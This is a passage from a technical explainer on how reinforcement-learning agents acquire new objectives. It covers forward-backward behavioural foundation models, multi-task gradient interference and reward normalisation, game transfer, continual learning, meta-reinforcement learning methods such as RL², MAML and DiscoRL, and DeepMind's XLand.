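The failure may also be partial. Suppose the apple is worth 1 when a lamp is on and nothing when it is off, and the lamp is on half the time. If the agent has no feature for the lamp, the best fit is to value the apple at 0.5. The agent will fetch the apple, but it will never wait for the lamp to come on. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that if the features can express the reward exactly, fitting the weights this way recovers it, and a perfectly trained agent will have the optimal policy.

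Barreto and colleagues note that for any reward, some set of features can express it, since the reward itself could be one of the features. But choosing that feature requires knowing the reward before training. Alternatively, every state can have its own feature. The successor features are then the expected discounted visits to each state, called the successor measure. They can evaluate any reward that depends only on the state. The corridor needs seven features, but an agent that sees the world through a camera would need too many features to be feasible.

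Even that would not cover every objective. The state would have to include a move counter to express the earlier reward for stopping after exactly ten moves, and counting from 0 to 10 would turn the seven cells into 77 states.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier compress the successor measure instead of choosing features by hand. They train two networks, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. The backward network B describes how to reach a state, and the forward network F describes what will follow from an action. Their product approximates the successor measure:

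F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ discounted future visits to s′, relative to how often s′ appears in the training data

The vector z identifies a policy, which always takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. During training, the agent tries many random values of z and learns from its movements without any reward. When a reward arrives, it needs only one calculation:

z = average of r(s) B(s) over stored states

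With this z, F(s, a, z) · z is the policy's own value function for the new reward. The policy picks the best action according to that value function, so it is optimal. If training is imperfect, the possible loss is proportional to the approximation error.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man. With the best d they tried, it matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. Without more training, it could also head for the nearer of two targets or avoid forbidden places, though its path in Ms. Pac-Man was not always the best.

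The size of d limits which goals the agent can pursue well. The method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Touati and Ollivier expect the method to capture long-range movement before fine detail, and in a maze with d = 25 the agent often stopped right next to its goal. If d is small, a forward-backward agent may leave out details that a later goal depends on, such as the lamp, even though, unlike MuZero, it has no single reward to bias what it represents.

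Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 states and ten actions, d must be at least 10,000, and with continuous states no finite d is enough. For any smaller d, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the values, but this is because rewards can themselves be arbitrarily large. If the agent treats a reward as zero, multiplying that reward by a million also multiplies the error by a million. The practical concern is how much of the available reward the agent fails to get, and only experiments can measure that.

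Zheng and colleagues also found a problem with training. F and the policies depend on each other, so the standard proof that learning will settle on an answer doesn't apply. In a toy world with three states, the method had not reached an exact solution after 100,000 updates. Their simpler version learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, then improves on that policy once for each reward. It did better than the original in eight of ten sets of tasks. Their abstract gives the average improvement as 24%, while the caption to their main results gives it as 1.4 times. But on a task with a robot arm and a cube, the two methods scored 3 and 2, while HILP, which learns distances to goals, scored 30. Learning without a reward still seems to favour some goals over others, depending on the method.

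### A humanoid with 45 rewards

Researchers call an agent of this kind a behavioural foundation model. Meta's version controls a simulated human body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues combined forward-backward learning with about 29 hours of recorded human movement, which encouraged it to move as people do (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). They then gave it 45 rewards for behaviour such as jumping and moving forward, and 50 poses to reach.

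They compared it with TD3, a standard learning algorithm that they trained from scratch for each reward and each pose, and with MPPI, a planner with access to the true simulator.

| Method | What it does for a new goal | Average reward | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Trains from scratch | 249.7 | 98% |
| MPPI | Plans every movement | 178.5 | 73% |
| Meta's model, 25 million parameters | Calculates z | 151.7 | 48% |
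| Meta's model, 288 million parameters | Calculates z | 179.9 | 66% |

The smaller model earned 61% as much reward as TD3, and the larger one 72%. Preparing for a new reward took about ten seconds, with seven spent scoring stored states and three calculating z. The planner needed at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained their online methods for 30 million steps each, or about 12 days of simulated movement. At that rate, one TD3 run for each of the 45 rewards would take 1.35 billion steps, while the general model needed only 30 million for all of them.

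Here, Millidge's trade-off between flexibility and performance meant losing 28% to 39% of the specialist's reward. That may overstate the practical difference, because the TD3 scores are the best of five runs, while the smaller model's are averages. Human judges also thought the two methods completed the reward tasks about equally often, and found the smaller model's movements more human-like in 83% of comparisons.

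A little practice may also shrink the gap. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that such models often contain better policies than the ones their formula for z selects. On several navigation and movement tasks, searching for a better z improved performance by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. Even a 40% gain would only raise the smaller humanoid model from 61% of TD3's reward to about 85%, so training on a single reward might still be worthwhile when quality matters more than time.

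The recorded movements also make some goals easier than others. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that their model struggles with tasks unlike the recordings, such as moving along the ground. Recordings of people dancing would help someone who wants the humanoid to dance, but it might need to be trained again to move in a way nobody ever has. Without recordings to guide it, forward-backward training on limited data can collapse into a few policies that are bad at most useful tasks.

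### One environment at a time

These methods can reuse most of their learning for a new goal, but only in the same environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as one trained for a fixed Markov decision process, meaning that the states, the actions and the rules for what follows from them stay the same. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines it for a given dynamical system. If the floor becomes slippery or someone adds a door, the successor measure changes, and the old value estimates may be wrong for every reward.

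Researchers are trying to include more variation within a single environment. *P-BFM* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that perceives the terrain. The reward determines what it tries to do, while the policy adjusts its movements to the ground. This helps with the kinds of terrain it trains on, but the agent has to learn about anything else a future goal might involve. Meta's model receives 358 numbers describing the position and movement of its own body. No reward based on those numbers could specify making a cup of tea, because none of them represents a kettle.

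## What happens when one network learns many objectives?

MuZero needed a separate network for each of the 57 Atari games. If one network learned them all, what it learned in one game, such as how to track a moving ball, might help in others. But training on each game would adjust the same weights, so a change that improves play in one game may worsen it in another. Researchers call this harm interference, or negative transfer.

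### A network with two weights

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. An objective's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Two objectives conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, which means a small training step on one makes the other worse.

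Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. The loss on objective A is the squared distance from (x, y) to the point (4, 0), and the loss on objective B is the squared distance to (−1, 1). At the start, A's gradient is (−8, 0) and B's is (2, −2). Their dot product is negative (−16), so they conflict. The simplest way to train on both is to add the gradients, which gives (−6, −2), and move the weights by −0.05 times this sum.

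| | Weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| After one joint step | (0.3, 0.1) | 13.7 | 2.5 | 16.2 |
| After one step with gradient surgery | (0.2, 0.3) | 14.5 | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| Lowest possible total | (1.5, 0.5) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

The joint step reduces the total loss but increases B's, because A's gradient is nearly three times as long as B's. The last row shows that no pair of weights suits both objectives. A network with four weights could use two for each objective and bring both losses to zero, so some interference comes from a shortage of capacity.

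### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict between gradients does little harm by itself, since the summed gradient is still the right direction for reducing the total loss. Conflict does more harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply, because a step then helps the dominant objective less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other objective more than predicted.

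Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If the dot product is negative, it replaces A's gradient with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

and does the same for B. In the example, the gradients become (−4, −4) and (0, −2), and a step of the same size now improves both objectives. The total falls slightly less than before. PCGrad can also get stuck where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the total could still fall, though the random variation in real training makes this unlikely.

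Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button. One ordinary network trained on all the tasks failed to learn half of them, whether there were 10 or 50. With PCGrad reducing the interference between tasks, one network learned all 10 in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50. Separate networks eventually did as well, but needed about 2 million more steps of experience for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

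Gradient surgery may not be necessary. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply adding up the losses. The simple method used standard techniques from single-task learning, including a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large weights and better scaling of rewards. None of the other methods consistently beat it in Meta-World or in three image-recognition tests. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with summed losses took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and two of the similar methods took more than a week because they calculate a separate gradient for every task.

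Kurin and colleagues suspect that Yu and colleagues' ordinary network did badly because nobody had normalised its rewards. They also suggest that the special methods work partly by preventing overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right. Kurin and colleagues don't rule out problems where summed losses would do worse, but their results make gradient conflict look less important than it did in 2020.

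### Rewards of different sizes

In many reinforcement-learning algorithms, the size of each update grows with the size of the rewards, so a game that awards thousands of points can dominate one that awards ten. Programmers often clip every reward to between −1 and 1, but this changes the objective, because an agent that gets the same reward for hitting a 10-point target as a 1,000-point target will go for whichever it can hit more often. Clipping also doesn't help if one game gives rewards far more often than another.

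Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, instead keep a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game, and train on

(G − μ) / σ

where G is the return. Suppose returns average 2,500 in one game, with a standard deviation of 200, and 15 in another, with a standard deviation of 2. A return of 2,600 in the first and 16 in the second both become 0.5. As the agent improves, μ and σ change, which would alter the meaning of everything the network has learned to predict. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time, so that its predictions in points stay the same.

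The effect on a single network playing all 57 Atari games was large. These are its median normalised scores:

| | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without PopArt, the network learned essentially nothing in at least half of the games when trained on the original rewards. A network with the same separate value outputs for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than the plain network, so extra capacity doesn't explain PopArt's improvement. The policy received no label for the game, so it had to identify the game from the screen.

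The PopArt network outperformed 57 separate DQN agents after training on 11.4 billion frames, the same total as the agents' 200 million each. But that total counts only one of the 24 copies that Hessel and colleagues trained at once to tune the settings. Better single-game agents also existed by then, such as Rainbow, which had a median score of 231%.

### When success in one task starves another

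Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, because the agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, show how this can make a mild conflict much worse. Their simplest example has two situations and two actions, and each situation rewards a different action. The agent has one weight that makes the same action more likely in both situations, so learning the right action for one interferes with learning the right action for the other.

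Let J₁ and J₂ be the agent's chances of acting correctly in the two situations. With very small training steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and swapping J₁ and J₂ gives the rate for J₂. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at 0.006. The agent gets better at what it can already do and worse at what it can't. Once it has mastered the first situation, the interference disappears, but J₂ is now so low that the agent hardly ever tries the action that would earn a reward. At J₂ = 0.1 it improves about an eighth as fast as it would at 0.5. On a graph of total reward, this looks like a long plateau.

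If a teacher showed the agent the correct action every time, the gradients would conflict just as much, but there would be no plateau. With eight situations instead of two, the agent tended to learn them one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

The remedy is to keep the agent's current preferences from determining all the data it learns from. The agent can take some actions at random, learn from other agents' experience, or practise neglected tasks more often. Engineers can also train a separate network for each task and then train one network to imitate them all. Schaul and colleagues worked mostly with toy problems. They note that plateaus are far from universal in larger systems, perhaps because common training techniques already prevent them.

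### One network for 41 games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, avoided the feedback between behaviour and data by training a transformer, the design behind modern language models, on recordings. These contained 4.1 billion steps of play in 41 Atari games, recorded while DQN agents were learning them, with all rewards clipped. The network learned to predict the future return, the next action and the next reward from the last few frames. Copying the recordings would have produced a mediocre player because they included a lot of bad play, so during a game the network first picked a return that was high but still plausible, and then an action that fit it.

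The largest version, with 200 million parameters, averaged 126% of the human score across the middle half of the games, while the recordings averaged 101%. Agents trained on a single game still did better. Performance rose reliably as the network grew from 10 million to 200 million parameters. But networks trained with CQL, an algorithm that learns value estimates from the same recordings, didn't improve with size, and the larger ones did much worse when they had to learn new games.

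Lee and colleagues left five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, out of the original training, then continued training on 1% of the recordings from each. This took 100,000 updates, compared with 10 million for the original training. Every method pretrained on the other 41 games beat CQL trained from scratch on the same small sample. The transformer did best, and larger transformers adapted better than smaller ones.

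These results understate the training needed to add an objective. Separate DQN agents had to learn every game, including the five new ones, to produce the recordings. If nobody had played a game, the network would have had to find out for itself which actions earn points. Lee and colleagues also used only games in which DQN had done much better than random play. They trained each network once, so chance may have affected some of the comparisons.

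### Moving a trained network to another game

Transferring a network between board games tests more directly whether old heuristics help with a new objective. Soemers and colleagues trained each network for 20 hours on eight graphics processors, then had it play a different game against a network trained for that game.

Changing the size of the board often did little harm to a network's play. Networks trained on a small board frequently beat networks trained on a larger one, even when they played on the larger board. This was partly because games on small boards are faster, so a network could practice more in 20 hours. A network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, won 97% of its games of full shogi without further training. Going from large boards to small ones worked less well.

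Transfer was much harder when the winning condition changed. One pair of games was Hex, in which players place stones to connect opposite sides of the board, and Misère Hex, in which making that connection loses. As in the version of chess where players try to lose their pieces, the moves are the same and the goal is reversed. Across the pairs with different winning conditions or board shapes, a transferred network rarely won many games without more training, and the heuristics it had learned were mostly useless or even harmful.

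Soemers and colleagues then gave each transferred network 20 more hours of training on its new game. Many became about as strong as networks trained only on that game, and some were clearly stronger, particularly in games about completing a line of pieces. But a few still lost nearly every game, especially after a change in the winning condition or a move from a larger board. Transfer from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, to ordinary Hex also went badly. Draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the old value estimates may have been misleading. In these cases, starting from random weights would have been better.

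It's hard to say how much training time transfer saved. Both networks trained for 20 hours on the new game, but the transferred network had already trained for 20 hours on another game. If they tied, transfer had saved no time on the new game. If the transferred network won, it could presumably have matched its opponent in less than 20 hours, but Soemers and colleagues didn't measure how much less.

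Training on several sets of rules from the start may avoid some of these problems. KataGo, for example, takes Go's scoring rules as an input, so one network can play under different rules.

### Learning one objective after another

An agent that gets its objectives one at a time can't train on them all together. Suppose the two-weight network trains only on A until it reaches (4, 0), where A's loss is zero, and then only on B until it reaches (−1, 1). Its loss on A is now 26, compared with 16 before any training. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. Continuing to practise A would prevent it, but the agent would then have to devote some of its training to every objective it needed to retain.

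Forgetting doesn't matter much to an agent that no longer needs the old objective. Loss of plasticity is more serious for re-learning, because the network becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a preprint of work that later appeared in *Nature*, trained networks on a sequence of thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With standard methods, the loss of plasticity could be severe. They solved the problem in these experiments with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting selected parts of the network to new starting values while the rest trains as usual. They also tried the method on a reinforcement-learning problem, but call that experiment preliminary.

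Resetting parts of a network could also erase something it still needs, so a remedy for lost plasticity may make forgetting worse. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) addresses both problems together. Researchers are still investigating why plasticity declines. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites competing explanations based on the curvature of the loss, along with a proposal to reduce churn, which is unintended change in a network's outputs for data it isn't currently training on.

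An agent can always avoid both problems by starting each objective with a new network, as AlphaZero did for each game. Loss of plasticity therefore limits how much training an agent can save by reusing a network, but it doesn't make a new objective require more training than learning it from scratch would.

### Does interference shrink with scale?

When a network learns objectives together, much of the interference between them looks temporary. PopArt nearly doubled the median Atari score by rescaling rewards, and summing the losses worked as well as gradient surgery once Kurin and colleagues had improved the rest of the training. Larger transformers were better at both old and new games. Specialists still outperformed the 200-million-parameter network, which could be a permanent disadvantage of generality, but the network could also have been too small.

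Learning objectives one after another looks less promising. Schaul and colleagues note that training on many tasks at once works much better than training on them in sequence, but say they don't know why. A bigger network would have more room for new skills, but size alone wouldn't stop training on a new task from overwriting weights that an old task depended on.

Even an agent with one final goal has to deal with interference between its subgoals. Schaul and colleagues suggest that in Ms. Pac-Man, collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts may interfere with one another, although all three serve the same score. A paperclip maximiser and an agent that wanted to build hospitals would both have to learn mining, metalworking and negotiation. Most of the interference would come from these shared subgoals, so it would make both agents harder to build without favouring either final goal.

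## Can a system learn how to learn new objectives faster?

MuZero was no better at learning its last Atari game than its first, because people had designed its learning procedure and experience never changed it. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the learning procedure itself, so that practice on many tasks makes the next one quicker to learn.

### Two loops

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high return on one task. Meta-reinforcement learning looks for a learning procedure, with adjustable settings θ, that earns a high return while it is still learning. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of the objective, which amounts to

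J(θ) = average over tasks M from p(M) of (G_{K+1} + G_{K+2} + … + G_H)

Here p(M) is the distribution the tasks are drawn from, H is the number of episodes the learner gets on each task, and G_i is its return in the i-th episode. The first K episodes are practice and don't count. Suppose the goal in the seven-cell corridor is in a random cell and the learner has five episodes to find and use it. If every episode counts, it should search quickly and then walk straight to the goal each time, but if the first is practice, it can take its time exploring in that episode.

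The inner loop is the learning within one task. The outer loop adjusts θ based on how well the inner loop did on many tasks. In the earlier sum, the outer loop adds to F, which developers spend once, and reduces the c they spend on each task.

Beck and colleagues point out that the outer loop needs much more data than ordinary training, and that the resulting learner may be less general because it is fitted to its training tasks. Human work is still needed, because people have to build those tasks instead of designing a learning algorithm.

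### A network that learns in its memory

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) proposed much the same design in the same month. Both use a recurrent network, which updates a memory at every step. The network receives its last action and the resulting reward along with any observation. Its memory lasts for one task and is blank at the start of the next. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the outer loop, adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward per task. After this training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes.

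Wang and colleagues trained such networks on two-armed bandits, which are imaginary slot machines with two arms. In one version, one arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the other on 25%, and which arm is better is chosen at random for each task. Each task lasts 100 pulls. A player that ignored its results would average 50 payouts, since it would pull the better arm half the time on average, while one that knew the better arm from the start would average 75.

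The table shows how a perfect reasoner's beliefs would change over the first four pulls of one task.

| Pull | Arm | Payout | Chance that arm 1 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | No | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | No | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 10% |

Because one arm is always good and the other bad, a failure on arm 1 is as much evidence for arm 2 as a payout on arm 2 would be. So the memory only needs to keep a running count of the evidence for each side. The network learns something like this count without anyone programming it in, because the outer loop favours weights that earn more over 100 pulls.

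Training lasted 20,000 tasks, or two million pulls. With their weights fixed, the networks then did about as well on new tasks as the Gittins index, a strong method from probability theory. Networks that weren't given their rewards as input did no better than chance. The results are averages for the best five of 100 combinations of settings, so the outer loop needed some tuning.

Duan and colleagues used more arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² averaged 83.5 payouts, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 439 and the Gittins index 464. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to copy it, so the lower score was due to the outer loop's training, not the size of the memory. The outer loop made up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000. If that means 250,000 pulls per update, the network may have needed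 250 million pulls to learn to play a machine for at most 500 pulls.

### A starting point that suits quick learning

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, uses gradient descent to learn each task, and also learns the weights that gradient descent starts from. It takes one or a few training steps on each task from the same starting weights, measures the loss after those steps, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that loss.

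This can lead to a different starting point from ordinary joint training. Suppose a network has one weight, w. Its loss is 5w² on task A and (w − 10)² on task B, and the inner loop takes one gradient step on the current task with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Loss on A after a step on A | Loss on B after a step on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (lowest total loss) | 83 | 0 | 44 |
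| 10 (lowest loss after one step) | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Task A's loss is so steep that a single step solves it from any starting weight, so that weight can be chosen to suit task B. The second network looks much worse than the first until it begins to learn.

*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) describes a simpler related method called Reptile. It trains for several steps on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained weights, and repeats this with other tasks.

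### A transformer that copies learning

Algorithm Distillation, from DeepMind, turns records of learning into a learner. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first trained an ordinary algorithm separately on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its early blunders to its final skill. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising

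loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | earlier history, current observation)

where aₜ is the action the original learner took at step t. The history has to cover several episodes. The learner's play improves from one episode to the next, so a transformer can predict its later actions accurately only if it works out how the learner would have improved.

On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty history, and its weights stay fixed. Its actions and rewards fill the history, and it keeps predicting what an improving learner would do next. One test used a dark room of 81 squares with an invisible goal. The agent knew its position but could find the goal only by reaching it and getting a reward. Laskin and colleagues report that their transformers learned such tasks from less experience than the algorithm they had copied.

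The Multi-Game Decision Transformer couldn't learn new games in this way, and Laskin and colleagues suspect that its history of a few frames was too short to show any improvement.

### Learning the update rule

A recurrent network's memory is limited, and a history of several episodes becomes impractical when each episode lasts thousands of steps. Another approach is to keep training a new network for every task but learn the rule that updates its weights. People normally write this rule as a formula, like AlphaZero's loss. Oh et al. (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, learned such a rule, including its alternative to a value function, from toy environments alone. The rule achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari games.

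A much larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 under the title *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. According to *disco rl*, DeepMind's summary of the work (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), many agents train at once, each in its own environment. Each agent produces a policy and some extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, defines the loss used to update both. The system then estimates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, and makes changes that would have improved it. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the loss it defines is useless at first. By the end, the extra predictions carried information about events such as large rewards in the near future.

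DeepMind learned one rule, Disco57, from the 57 Atari games and tested it on two sets of environments not used in its training, ProcGen and DMLab-30. It then added those 46 environments to the training set and learned a second rule, Disco103. It also tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks, including unseen ones with very different observations and actions. They also found that the rule improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

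*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a smaller experiment with the same method, reports how much compute the original used. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or 34 billion in all. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of third-generation TPUs. These chips have two cores each, so Disco103 took roughly 61,000 TPU-hours, as much as 128 of MuZero's Atari runs. If the rule halved the compute needed for a run that size, it would take 256 games to save as much compute as was spent discovering it. Other researchers don't need to repeat that discovery, because DeepMind has published Disco103.

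DiscoRL passes on a way of learning but no skill at any particular game. Every new agent starts with random weights and needs its own training run, which lasted between 20 million and 200 million steps during discovery. RL² adapts to a new slot machine within 100 pulls, but it can do this only for slot machines.

Two independent tests of Disco103 gave mixed results. Gaspard compared it with DQN on six tasks, using small networks and four million steps. DQN did better on four, including the two that were new to Disco103 (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum and landing a spacecraft). Disco103 did better on Q*bert, by 874 points to 409, and more narrowly on Seaquest. This was a hard test of Disco103, since the Atari agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen and trained for much less time than the agents used to discover the rule.

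Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired agents trained by Disco103 with a partner that was also learning, which had not happened during discovery. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. When Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score fell by 0.12, so the partner had done most of the improving. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard hand-designed algorithm.

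### When the new task is unlike the old ones

A learner gets faster by exploiting what its training tasks have in common. Wang and colleagues show how much this can help, using an 11-armed bandit that lasts only five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicates which arm gives 5. A reward of 0.2, for example, means arm 2. Their network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, averaging 20.55 in total. Trying the first ten arms one by one, and staying with the best once it was found, would average 11.

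But if the code changed after training so that 0.2 meant arm 3, a network still using the old code would pull a poor arm four times. It would average 4.55, well below the simple search that relies on no assumptions about the eleventh arm.

Wang and colleagues did change the distribution of their two-armed tasks between training and testing. Networks trained on linked arms, where one is good whenever the other is bad, did worse when the arms' chances of reward were independent, because a failure on one arm no longer meant that the other was good. Networks trained on independent arms did worse on linked arms than the first group, because they hadn't learned to use the link.

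Some changes did no harm: networks trained on arms that paid out 25% and 75% of the time did at least as well on arms that paid out 40% and 60% of the time as networks trained on the 40% and 60% arms. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines an out-of-distribution task as one that can occur in testing but had no chance of occurring in training. The 40% and 60% task meets that definition, but the networks had learned to exploit the link between the arms, and that link still held.

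The choice of outer loop also matters. Laskin and colleagues used a ten-armed bandit in which the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms in 95% of training tasks and even-numbered arms in 95% of test tasks. RL² and Algorithm Distillation both learned well on tasks like those in training, but Algorithm Distillation did better when the favoured arms switched. This is probably because RL² is trained to maximise reward on the training tasks, so it should learn to neglect even-numbered arms, whereas Algorithm Distillation copied UCB, a hand-designed method that doesn't favour any arm in advance.

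The result was milder in navigation. Duan and colleagues trained RL² in mazes five cells wide and tested it in mazes nine cells wide. It still found the target in 97% of first attempts, compared with 99% in the small mazes. However, it was worse at using what it had found. Its second attempt was at least as quick as its first in only 71% of the large mazes, down from 92% of the small ones.

Gaspard tested whether random environments could replace human-designed ones as training tasks. His sixteen training environments were neural networks with random weights, which determined what each action did and how much reward it earned. On four new environments of the same kind, agents using the resulting learning rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On all six human-designed tasks, the rule beat its untrained version but lost to DQN. Gaspard can't tell whether the training environments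 were too narrow or the training was too short.

### Comparison with ordinary pretraining

Many studies of meta-reinforcement learning test it only on variations of one task, such as making a simulated animal run backwards instead of forwards. Mandi and colleagues used more varied tasks and compared three meta-reinforcement learning methods with a simple alternative called fine-tuning. For this, they trained one network on all the training tasks together, then continued training it on the new task.

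| Test | Training tasks | New tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game | Up to 10,000 levels | 20 levels | Fine-tuning did best, and RL² didn't improve with practice |
| Robot arm | 10 | 1, in each of five versions | Fine-tuning equalled Reptile and beat PEARL |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | Training from scratch was competitive with every method |

PEARL, the third method, uses recent experience to infer which task it is facing and doesn't update its weights on the new task. It failed to adapt in both tests where Mandi and colleagues tried it. They suspect that their training tasks looked too different from one another. A network that can recognise tasks by how they look never has to learn to identify them from rewards, so it can't use rewards to identify an unfamiliar task.

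These results suggest that much of the benefit people had credited to meta-learning came from practising on many tasks. Fine-tuning is also simpler and needs less computing in advance. But ten games are very few for learning how to learn new ones, so no meta-learning method had much chance to show its strengths on Atari. Mandi and colleagues could also test RL² only on Coinrun. Their study predates DiscoRL, whose designers report success with 57 and then 103 environments. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) still described a severe lack of comparisons between ways of meta-learning these algorithms.

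### What the outer loop assumes about goals

Meta-learning strengthens the appeal to a general learner because learning a new objective can take a hundred pulls instead of millions. But a learner that has become fast through practice contains information about its past objectives, which weakens the appeal. Millidge's trade-off then applies to the learner as well as to the policy it produces.

Which goals are at a disadvantage depends on the training tasks, and sometimes even opposite goals do equally well. In the bandit with 75% and 25% arms, an engineer could reverse the network's reward signal so that it counted every payout as a failure. The 25% arm would then succeed 75% of the time, which makes this another task from the same distribution. The network would therefore learn to avoid payouts as quickly as it had learned to get them. But in the 11-armed bandit, reversing the rewards would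 ruin the code, and the network would lose its advantage.

Designers also partly choose the outer loop's assumptions. Someone who wanted a machine to pursue an unusual goal could include similar goals among its training tasks, though they would have to build those tasks and find a way to score them. They could also make the range of tasks so wide that few goals seem unusual, as DeepMind tried to do with an agent called AdA in a simulated world called XLand.

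A learner can also have a fallback for when its assumptions are wrong. RL² with fixed weights can adapt only through its memory, so it can't recover if the memory works badly on a new task. MAML's inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, which can keep improving the network long after the first few steps. Mandi and colleagues cite work in which adding weight updates also helped memory-based learners adapt to unfamiliar tasks. An agent that kept a slow, general learner alongside its fast one could still pursue an unfamiliar goal. It would need about as much training as learning from scratch, plus whatever training it took to discover that its shortcuts didn't work.

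## Does training on a vast range of tasks remove the need to retrain?

DeepMind (2021) built XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own games. DeepMind hoped that an agent trained on enough of these games could play a new one without further training.

### How XLand makes a game

A program builds each landscape from a small set of tiles, with floors at different heights and ramps between them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes. The program then adds objects in four shapes and three colours, and up to three players. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or a player back to its starting place after three seconds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

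A goal is a statement about the current state of the world, and a player earns a point for every step on which its goal is true. In the basic statements, one thing is or isn't near, on, holding or seeing another. A goal can combine these statements with "and" and "or".

| Game | First player's goal | Second player's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and seek | I see my opponent | My opponent doesn't see me |
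| Capture the cube | The black cube is on the blue floor and not on the red floor | The black cube is on the red floor and not on the blue floor |
| A cooperative game | The yellow pyramid is near the yellow sphere | The same |

Goals built from about 200 basic statements, with three alternatives of three statements each, give more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The agent trained on about 700,000 games, so almost any game it meets later will be new.

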